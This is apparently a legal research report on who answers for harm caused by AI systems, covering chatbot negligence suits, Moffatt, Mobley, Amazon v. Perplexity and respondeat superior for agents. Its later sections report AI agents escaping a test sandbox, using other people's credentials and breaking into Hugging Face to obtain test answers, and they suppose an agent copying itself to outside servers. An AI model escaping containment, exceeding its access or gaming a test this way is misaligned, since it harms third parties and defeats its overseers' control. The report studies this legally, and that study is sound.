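A deliberate killing by the user is an obvious candidate for a superseding cause, which would relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under the general American rule, however, a crime does not relieve the earlier wrongdoer if the risk of such a crime was part of what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a security guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked remains liable if a thief steals from it.

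Two cases could lead the Florida court to opposite conclusions. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a man it knew was drunk, who then shot his former girlfriend. Joshi's suit includes a similar claim for negligent entrustment, alleging that OpenAI gave a dangerous thing to someone unfit to have it. But a shop assistant can see that a customer is drunk. If only software processed the gunman's messages, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI knew what they contained, the problem that Judge Seeborg left unresolved in *Bouck*.

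In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected claims against companies whose video games, film and websites had allegedly influenced a boy who shot and killed three fellow students in Kentucky. The court considered his reaction too unusual to foresee and treated the killings as a superseding cause. OpenAI can cite this case, but the games were the same for every player, whereas ChatGPT allegedly answered one man's questions about where and when he would find the most victims.

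Designing a product to refuse requests for help with an attack is also evidence that the developer foresaw such requests. Foresight alone cannot be enough for liability, because every knife maker foresees stabbings, and because companies would then increase their liability by adding safeguards. Joshi's case would be much stronger if she could show that the messages revealed the plan and that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the answers.

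Joshi must still prove that ChatGPT made a difference. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a California case, *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, for the test of whether a defendant's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Her complaint uses a similar phrase, though the shooting happened in Florida. OpenAI could argue that the gunman would have attacked anyway, or could have found the same information elsewhere. This argument may be weaker in a graver case, because a student can probably work out alone when a campus is busy, but a person with no scientific training probably could not work out alone how to make a pathogen.

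If the judge holds that a user's deliberate crime relieves the developer of liability as a matter of law, a developer could cite the ruling after an attack that killed fifty people, because the basic rule does not depend on the number of victims. If the judge leaves foreseeability to the jury, later courts will have less of a rule to follow.

### How mock jurors divided the fault

If more than one person is at fault, a jury may have to divide the blame in percentages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026) tested how people do this when AI is involved. In the experiment, 199 American mock jurors each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

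Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could change their answers.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. In the manuscript case, three of them each initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their answers differed when they had to leave the AI out.

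| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second kept the other three shares in proportion. The third reduced the deployer's share and increased the victim's and the user's.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the deployer did not receive the AI's full share. This is the relevant figure if a company should answer for everything its system does. But many of these participants, like the second one, had scaled up the remaining shares. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the deployer received less blame than this scaling would have given it.

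Participants rarely changed their findings to produce a particular payment. After learning about a legal threshold that could change who paid, they moved their findings across it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant made what they called "a small adjustment", lowering the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which was just enough to let the victim recover money.

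The participants read short descriptions alone online, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together. All four cases also involved unintended harm, so they do not show how jurors would divide fault between an AI company and a murderer. Many jurors might assign almost all of it to the murderer, who usually cannot pay.

Florida law may limit that division. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Wal-Mart car park, the Florida Supreme Court refused to let businesses accused of poor security reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. The legislature changed this rule for property owners in 2023. OpenAI does not own the campus, so Joshi can argue that the older rule still applies to the company.

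## Moffatt v. Air Canada and Mobley v. Workday: answering for deployed software

A company usually pays for the mistakes its employees make at work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. More and more companies give that work to software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's wrong answer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let job applicants sue the company that supplied employers with screening software. Neither ruling treated the software as an employee, though lawyers often discuss both as if they had.

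### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price and applied for a refund within a week. Air Canada refused, though one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

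According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

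Rivers held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not on the basis of agency. A business must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and it is liable if a customer reasonably relies on a careless misstatement and loses money. Rivers saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another. He also found that the airline had been careless, although he had no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot. In *Walters*, by contrast, the Georgia judge refused to infer negligence from a false answer alone.

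Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees. His ruling contains two addition errors of ten dollars each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.

### How a small ruling travelled

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and no court has to follow its decisions. It can accept evidence that a court would exclude, and it decided this case from written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

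Lawyers around the world began discussing the ruling within days. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message sent to an academic mailing list five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, but reported that another list was already "going full tilt" over it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called it a milestone. The American publication Business Law Today acknowledges that the tribunal is not a court, but cites its decision as a reminder that companies are liable "for the actions of their AI tools".

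The ruling was attractive because it came early, it takes ten minutes to read, and hardly anyone thinks the airline should have won. But retellings have exaggerated it. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, writes that Air Canada argued its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but this was Rivers's description of an argument the airline had not spelled out. The chatbot also may not have been AI in today's sense. Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If an employee wrote the answer in advance, the case has little to do with unpredictable outputs.

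On its facts, *Moffatt* makes a company responsible for what its website tells customers who rely on it. The landlord could use that rule against the tenant-screening company if the company's chatbot gave him a false answer that cost him money. The nurse could not use it, because she never relied on the answer, and neither could the owner of a computer system that an AI agent had broken into.

### A supplier as the employers' agent

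Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday replied that it was only a software vendor.

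Those statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent because employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interviews. It did not matter that software performed this function. She cited a 1982 case in which a court held a benefits administrator liable as an employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. She reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

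Lin did not extend this to every vendor. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer who didn't know what the tool was doing could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the statutes didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. Lin thought the statutes refer to agents in order to close that gap.

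She nevertheless dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination. He had alleged at most that Workday knew about its software's effects, which is not enough to show intent. His surviving claims were for disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group. Those claims require no proof of intent, so Lin did not have to decide whose state of mind counts when software makes the choice.

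The agent in *Mobley* is Workday the company, not its program. Agency law more often makes the principal, the person an agent acts for, pay for what the agent does, but Judge Lin's reading of the statutes lets applicants sue the agent itself. The tribunal in *Moffatt* made the deployer pay without asking who had built the chatbot, while *Mobley* allows claims against the deployers' supplier. A court could accept both rulings and hold both the deployer and the supplier liable.

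It is less clear whether *Mobley* would apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. If landlords let the screening company's software turn tenants away, that company resembles Workday. The developer that rents the model to the company has not taken over any landlord's decisions, so it resembles the spreadsheet maker. But unlike a spreadsheet, the model takes part in the decision.

*Mobley* also depends on the words "any agent" in three federal statutes, and a family suing over a chemical attack under state negligence law could not rely on those words. Its reading of the statutes is only a trial judge's ruling on a complaint. Workday's best argument was that the statutes make employers liable for their agents without making the agents liable too. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late, because it did so only at the hearing, and added that the argument was wrong anyway.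 An appeals court might examine it more closely.

### Thousands of plaintiffs and no finding yet

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged forty and over to join his age claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Her decision was preliminary, and courts examine such groups more closely after discovery (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In March 2026 Lin held that the age statute protects applicants from disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed claims under California law even from people who had applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

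In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes, including Black applicants and women. They say Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 (Black Information Network, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

Workday filed its opposition on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's argument that each employer switches on and configures the features, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. If the evidence shows that recruiters made the decisions themselves, Workday could win without any court rejecting her account of agency.

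### Authority, employment and fault

Under the general law, a legal agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The rules for contracts then differ from the rules for injuries.

An agent with authority can bind its principal to a contract. The authority is actual if it comes from what the principal has told the agent it may do, and apparent if it comes from what the principal has led outsiders to believe. If an airline puts a clerk at a refund desk, a customer can reasonably assume that the clerk may promise refunds, even if the staff manual doesn't allow it. A human clerk in the chatbot's place might have bound Air Canada through apparent authority.

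An employer is liable for injuries that its employees wrongfully cause within the scope of their employment, a rule lawyers call respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). If a delivery driver runs somebody over on the daily round, the employer is liable even if it chose and trained the driver well. It usually isn't liable if the driver was taking the van to another city to see a friend, which judges call a frolic. A company is also usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, whose work it doesn't control in detail.

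The employer can be liable without being at fault itself, but only if the driver did something wrong. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so a court that applied the rule to an AI agent would have to ask whether a person who acted the same way would have been careless.

### A reinstated policy and a bitcoin price

Courts attributed the acts of programs to companies long before chatbots. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver with lapsed car insurance had an accident and then paid the premium. State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. The company argued that the computer's mistake should not bind it, but a federal appeals court disagreed. The judges reasoned that a computer acts only on the data and instructions people give it, and traced the mistake to State Farm's staff.

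In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to consider knowledge as well as action. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in 2017 an error in its systems cut off its price data. B2C2, a trading firm, had written its program to quote an extreme fallback price when the market had too few orders. The program sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

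Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which depended on whether B2C2 had known that the buyers were mistaken. No human at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the fallback price to exploit a mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

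The majority was considering deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Its test works poorly for a language model, because the developer trains the model on examples instead of writing a rule for each answer, and may never have thought about a particular output. The same difficulty arose in *Starbuck*. Lord Mance's approach is easier to apply to language models. A court could ask what a reasonable employee would have concluded from reading a conversation in which someone planned an attack, though this would in effect hold the company responsible for not having read it.

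The reasoning in *Bockhorst* is also dated, since a model's behaviour does not come only from people's instructions. The result is easier to defend, because State Farm chose to let a computer issue its policies.

### Treating an AI system like an employee

Lior proposes applying respondeat superior directly to AI systems. The usual reasons for the rule fit them well. A company that benefits from a risky activity should bear its costs and can insure against them, and liability encourages it to choose and supervise its workers carefully. The rule also lets victims recover damages when the worker cannot pay, which is always the case with an AI system.

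Mukherjee and Chang (2026) object in *Operational Agency* that software cannot be a legal agent because it cannot consent. They add that an autonomous system devises its own methods, which weakens the control and foresight that justify making a principal liable. A company could then argue that the system's act was unauthorised and unforeseeable.

This argument has some force in contract law, where authority depends on what the principal communicated. It is weaker for injuries, because employers are liable for careless driving even though they never authorise it. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, which flooded the dock and damaged it. No one could have predicted that particular act, but the court held the government liable because damage by returning sailors is a normal risk of running a ship.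 Unexpected behaviour is just as normal a risk of running AI agents, some of which have already broken into other companies' computers. A California statute, AB 316, rules out part of the autonomy argument.

Lior goes further and claims that AI systems "have no frolics to engage in", because everything they do serves purposes that people coded into them. This is too simple for systems that learn much of their behaviour in training. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its computing bill, and the agent breaks into a stranger's servers to use them for free. The agent is still doing its job, though by forbidden means, and employers are often liable when employees do that. If the agent instead copies itself to an outside server for reasons unrelated to the task, the act looks much more like a frolic. American courts commonly ask whether the employee meant to serve the employer, and it is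 hard to see how they would apply this test to software.

A better reason to drop the exception is that it would leave the victim of a software frolic with nobody to sue, whereas the victim of a human frolic can still sue the employee. A court that excused the company because of a software frolic would have accepted the argument that Rivers found remarkable.

A court would still have to decide who the employer is. Lior would choose whoever has the most power to monitor and guide the system, usually the developer at first and the deployer once such agents are in wide use. If several companies share control, each would be liable for the whole loss. Victims of a catastrophe would depend on that rule, because a small deployer could not pay and might have had no means of changing the model. The developer would probably reply that it was an independent contractor or merely sold a tool.

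### Intent without a mind

Respondeat superior cannot satisfy a state-of-mind requirement if no employee had that state of mind. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang cite the case as an example of the nearest human being blamed regardless of how much control they had.

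Their remedy is to treat a system's observable behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, without making the system a legal person. A court would examine three features:

- **Goal-directedness** would stand in for intent.
- **Predictive processing**, the system's capacity to anticipate consequences, would stand in for foresight.
- **Safety architecture** would show how much care people had taken.

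The court would then map how the developer, any company that modified the model, the deployer and the user each contributed, and divide responsibility among them. In the main example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user never asked for copying and the developer never knew of the request, so a search for one guilty person would fail.

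The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin made a simpler proposal in 2024. They regard AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and would hold the people who build and use them to objective standards. The law could, for instance, require reasonable care or presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Courts already know how to apply such standards. But that presumption would be controversial where a statute requires actual intent, as it did for Mobley's failed claims.

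Mukherjee and Chang's parallel with Roman law shows how liability could vary with the instructions given. Roman law treated enslaved people as property, yet many ran businesses. A master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered, but his liability for other business was capped at the value of the fund he had entrusted to the enslaved person. A similar cap might suit an AI agent that buys supplies on a fixed budget. It would not help people injured by a computer worm, because their losses are unrelated to the agent's budget.

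Using a system's behaviour as a proxy for human intent can also mislead courts. A developer that worked hard to prevent intrusions could appear to have intended one because its model planned it step by step, while a developer that tested nothing could appear innocent because its model stumbled into the same intrusion. Evidence about safeguards could correct these errors, but courts can already consider such evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

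## Amazon v. Perplexity and the Hugging Face intrusion: AI agents entering computer systems

The main American statute against hacking punishes "whoever" intentionally enters a computer without authorization. In 2026, judges and lawyers had to ask who that is when an AI agent enters the computer. One agent was shopping on Amazon for its users. Others were OpenAI models that left a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A federal appeals court has published an opinion in the shopping dispute, but there is no known ruling on the break-in, which matters far more for safety.

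### Entering on purpose and without permission

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to protect government and financial computers. It later extended the Act to practically any computer connected to the internet. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, but a victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can also sue. Under the provision Amazon used, the victim must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded their authorization, and obtained information.

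"Intentionally" applies to the entry, so the intruder need not have meant to do any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had written it to get into other people's computers but had not meant to crash them, and an appeals court upheld his conviction.

The Act does not define "without authorization". An outsider who steals a password clearly has none, but the question is harder when the account holder agrees and the owner of the computer objects. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company called Power gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page, and Facebook users let it send messages through their accounts. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had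 given permission.

### Whose visit to Amazon it was

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon alleged in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into the store. Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

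On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she treated Amazon's refusal as decisive regardless of what the customer had allowed, much as the Ninth Circuit had in *Power Ventures*. The appeals court paused her order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

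On August 4 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had applied the Act to AI agents before. Writing for three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that only a person or a company can be the Act's "whoever", so the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person". Judge Smith also reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it. Only the customer's browser had communicated with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, so it was the customer who had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

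The court found that Perplexity had probably not entered Amazon's computer systems at all, which made authorization irrelevant. It therefore never decided whether Amazon's refusal overrode the customer's consent, which the two companies had been arguing about for a year.

*Power Ventures* looked like an obstacle because the opinion implied that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. Smith replied that the earlier judges had assumed this "without discussion". Courts can often avoid an awkward precedent by showing that nobody argued the point. This is modest evidence against lock-in, and it suggests that later judges may be just as free to set aside whatever Smith assumed.

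He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even in a civil suit. Under Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might have been accomplices to a federal crime for shopping with a browser.

The opinion is weakest on the California statute, which also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant its next instructions, so they arguably caused the access. The court dismissed this possibility in one paragraph, repeating that the user was the person who mattered.

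Smith took unusual care to limit the ruling. He wrote that it established no new legal regime for AI agents, applied only to the facts in the record, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant did. He also left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry. Because the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, it was only predicting that Amazon would probably lose on access.

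On August 18, Amazon asked the court to reconsider its ruling. Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents, according to the petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* describes the petition as a request to the full court. The court rejected it on September 10 and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The suit continues. Before the appeal was decided, Chesney had set trial for September 27, 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

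Perplexity makes the same argument here as in its copyright cases, where it says that users make the copies. In this case an appeals court has agreed, and trial judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are also based, have to respect that ruling on similar facts.

### Five days without a culprit

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and it ran them in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model never intended for release, found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the test environment with code packages. They used it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

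OpenAI's later technical report dates the first use of that escape route to July 8 and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13. Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described more than 17,000 recorded events and an attack driven "end to end" by an autonomous agent. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it.

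OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate strange activity by their test agents. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its agents had carried out the intrusion.

For five days after the disclosure, the public knew what the agent had done but not who was running it. Every theory of attribution assumes that the victim can find someone to attribute the act to, but Kenneth Zeran never found his hoaxer. Hugging Face was better placed because its records contained the address of an OpenAI server, but a more careful operator might not have left that trace.

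According to the technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. When it disclosed the intrusion, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

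According to OpenAI, the models also entered four accounts belonging to other people, on four other services, using login details already exposed online. They used one account to store data and another as a relay, and only read the contents of the remaining two. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and worked from there. Modal said its own platform had not been compromised.

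After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its test records, found similar incidents and disclosed them within days. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that several Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations during security tests, and that two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no internet access.

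### Who intended the intrusion

The Ninth Circuit's description of an AI agent as a tool is bad for OpenAI in one respect. OpenAI trained the models, set the task and ran the test, with no customer involved. If the agents were a tool, they were OpenAI's tool, and the statute's "whoever" includes companies.

That does not show that OpenAI intended the entry. On the published facts, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face or knew at the time that they had. An OpenAI employee who hacked a rival on the company's behalf would supply the intention, but no court has yet held that a model can. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's technical post-mortem, quoted by Fortune (2026), thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Under *Morris*, that would matter little if a human had sent the agent there.

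Cohen and colleagues argue that a company might meet the recklessness standard in one provision of the CFAA by switching off safeguards and running a capable model in an environment with some connection to the outside. But the provision, as they quote it, covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is therefore enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI's carelessness about containment does not meet that requirement.

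Their precedents have the same weakness. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car, but the carmaker had meant to send the update. Morris had also meant his program to spread. OpenAI meant its models to break into the targets in its own test, which it was entitled to attack, so a prosecutor had no unlawful intention to carry over to Hugging Face.

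A court could instead infer intent from the agents' behaviour, as Mukherjee and Chang propose. The agents searched for a way in and used other people's credentials, which would be strong evidence of purpose. But this approach might work badly in cases like Anthropic's incidents. A model that has been told it has no internet access may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise, and it is hard to say what unlawful purpose its behaviour would reveal.

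An executive order of June 2, 2026, increased the political pressure to prosecute, at least formally, by directing the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally. Prosecutors must still prove every element of the crime, because an executive order cannot remove one.

Lawyers in London reached similar conclusions about how the Computer Misuse Act 1990 would apply if the incident had happened in Britain rather than America. Section 1 applies to a person who causes a computer to do something with intent to secure access that the person knows is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya writes in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that this intent was apparently missing.

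Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, and "doing an act" includes causing one. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, says the defendant must still have known that the act was unauthorised, and that recklessness applies only to its effects. On that reading, section 3 would not reach a company that was unaware of the act. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law and asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

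### What OpenAI knew before July 8

A negligence claim would not require proof of intent, because it would rest on OpenAI's alleged failure to contain its models. For this reason, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects civil claims to present fewer conceptual difficulties than criminal charges. Vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, would not require proof of OpenAI's intent either, but the firm considers it untested for AI agents.

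OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings:

- On May 13 an agent in a training run used somebody's exposed login token to look for a file on Hugging Face.
- By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the package software to get internet access. An internal team noticed some forbidden access at around that time.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity that staff traced to the security test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
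- On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package software. They took it offline and closed the known routes, and security testing resumed on July 7.

The next day, agents started getting out through a different flaw. OpenAI accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

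Walters lost against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a careful company would have done. A plaintiff here would start with a chronology that OpenAI itself published. The flaw used on July 8 was unknown, but agents had already broken through the package software twice to finish a task, so it would be hard for OpenAI to call the escape unforeseeable.

 OpenAI could answer that it did respond on July 5, and that Hugging Face's own systems had flaws too.

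The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face had to spend money investigating, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, but nobody was injured. In many states the economic loss rule, the subject of those 461 construction cases, could limit a negligence claim for such costs. The CFAA lets victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it excludes civil suits over the negligent design of software. Hugging Face might therefore have to prove intent to recover under the CFAA, and a negligence claim, which requires no intent, may not cover its losses. If a worm shut down a hospital and killed patients, the economic loss rule would not limit negligence claims for those deaths.

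Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI never sold the research model. It does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the version it tested, which had reduced safeguards. The malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, but it too applies only to a product that somebody supplied.

### An incident without a case

No lawsuit or criminal charge over the intrusion had come to light by late August 2026, but state officials had begun to ask questions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states. Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that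 OpenAI had said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research systems.

Alabama is investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law. A case under that law might depend on what OpenAI told the public about its safety, and a court could decide it without ruling on whose act the intrusion was.

Hugging Face has good reasons not to sue. OpenAI is its customer, helped with its investigation and gave it access to a programme for cyber defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for the collaboration. The CFAA gives victims two years to bring a claim, so the company could still sue. If it settles privately or does nothing, no judge will rule on the intrusion.

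The lack of a criminal charge sets no precedent on whether the conduct was lawful, but it does affect which precedents exist. Amazon and Perplexity are rivals in AI shopping with a commercial reason to fight, so their dispute reached an appeals court within nine months. The next judge who has to decide whether a developer "accessed" a computer through its model will find an opinion about shopping but none about the July break-in.

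### Sorting agents by how people work with them

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts look at the relationship between the person's plan and what the agent did, and find the point at which the agent departed from its assigned task. The main evidence would be the log of the person's interaction with the agent. Yao distinguishes three such relationships and matches each with existing law.

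- **Pure tool use.** The person controls each step. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- **Collaborative planning.** Either the person sets the goal and the agent works out the means, or the agent gives advice and the person carries it out. Courts would borrow from the rules on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misstatement.
- **Autonomous drift.** The agent changes its intermediate goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with anyone. Courts would compare this to an employee's frolic and consider strict product liability.

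In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but hardly to spend that much. A court that asked only whether he had "used" the agent would overlook the difference between what he authorised and what it did.

The shopping case fits the framework easily because the customer chooses the goal and the Assistant chooses the clicks. The intrusion is harder to classify. The agents kept to their goal of solving the test but used means that nobody had approved, which looks like drift. Under the traditional rule, a frolic excuses the employer, and Yao's alternative, strict product liability, fits badly with a model that OpenAI never sold. The framework also focuses on the agent and the person instructing it, whereas Hugging Face was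 a third party.

Yao's emphasis on logs is more useful here. OpenAI's records show when its agents left the test and what its staff knew by then, and requiring companies to keep such records would help any later victim. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard includes record-keeping and checks that an agent is staying within its limits.

### Citing the shopping case after a break-in

Suppose Hugging Face did sue OpenAI in California. Both sides would cite *Amazon*, but the facts differ on almost everything the court relied on.

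| | Shopping on Amazon | Entering Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | The customer | OpenAI |
| Where the requests came from | The customer's browser | OpenAI's test environment, partly through other services |
| Permission | The customer consented and Amazon objected | None |
| Who wanted the visit | The customer | Apparently nobody |

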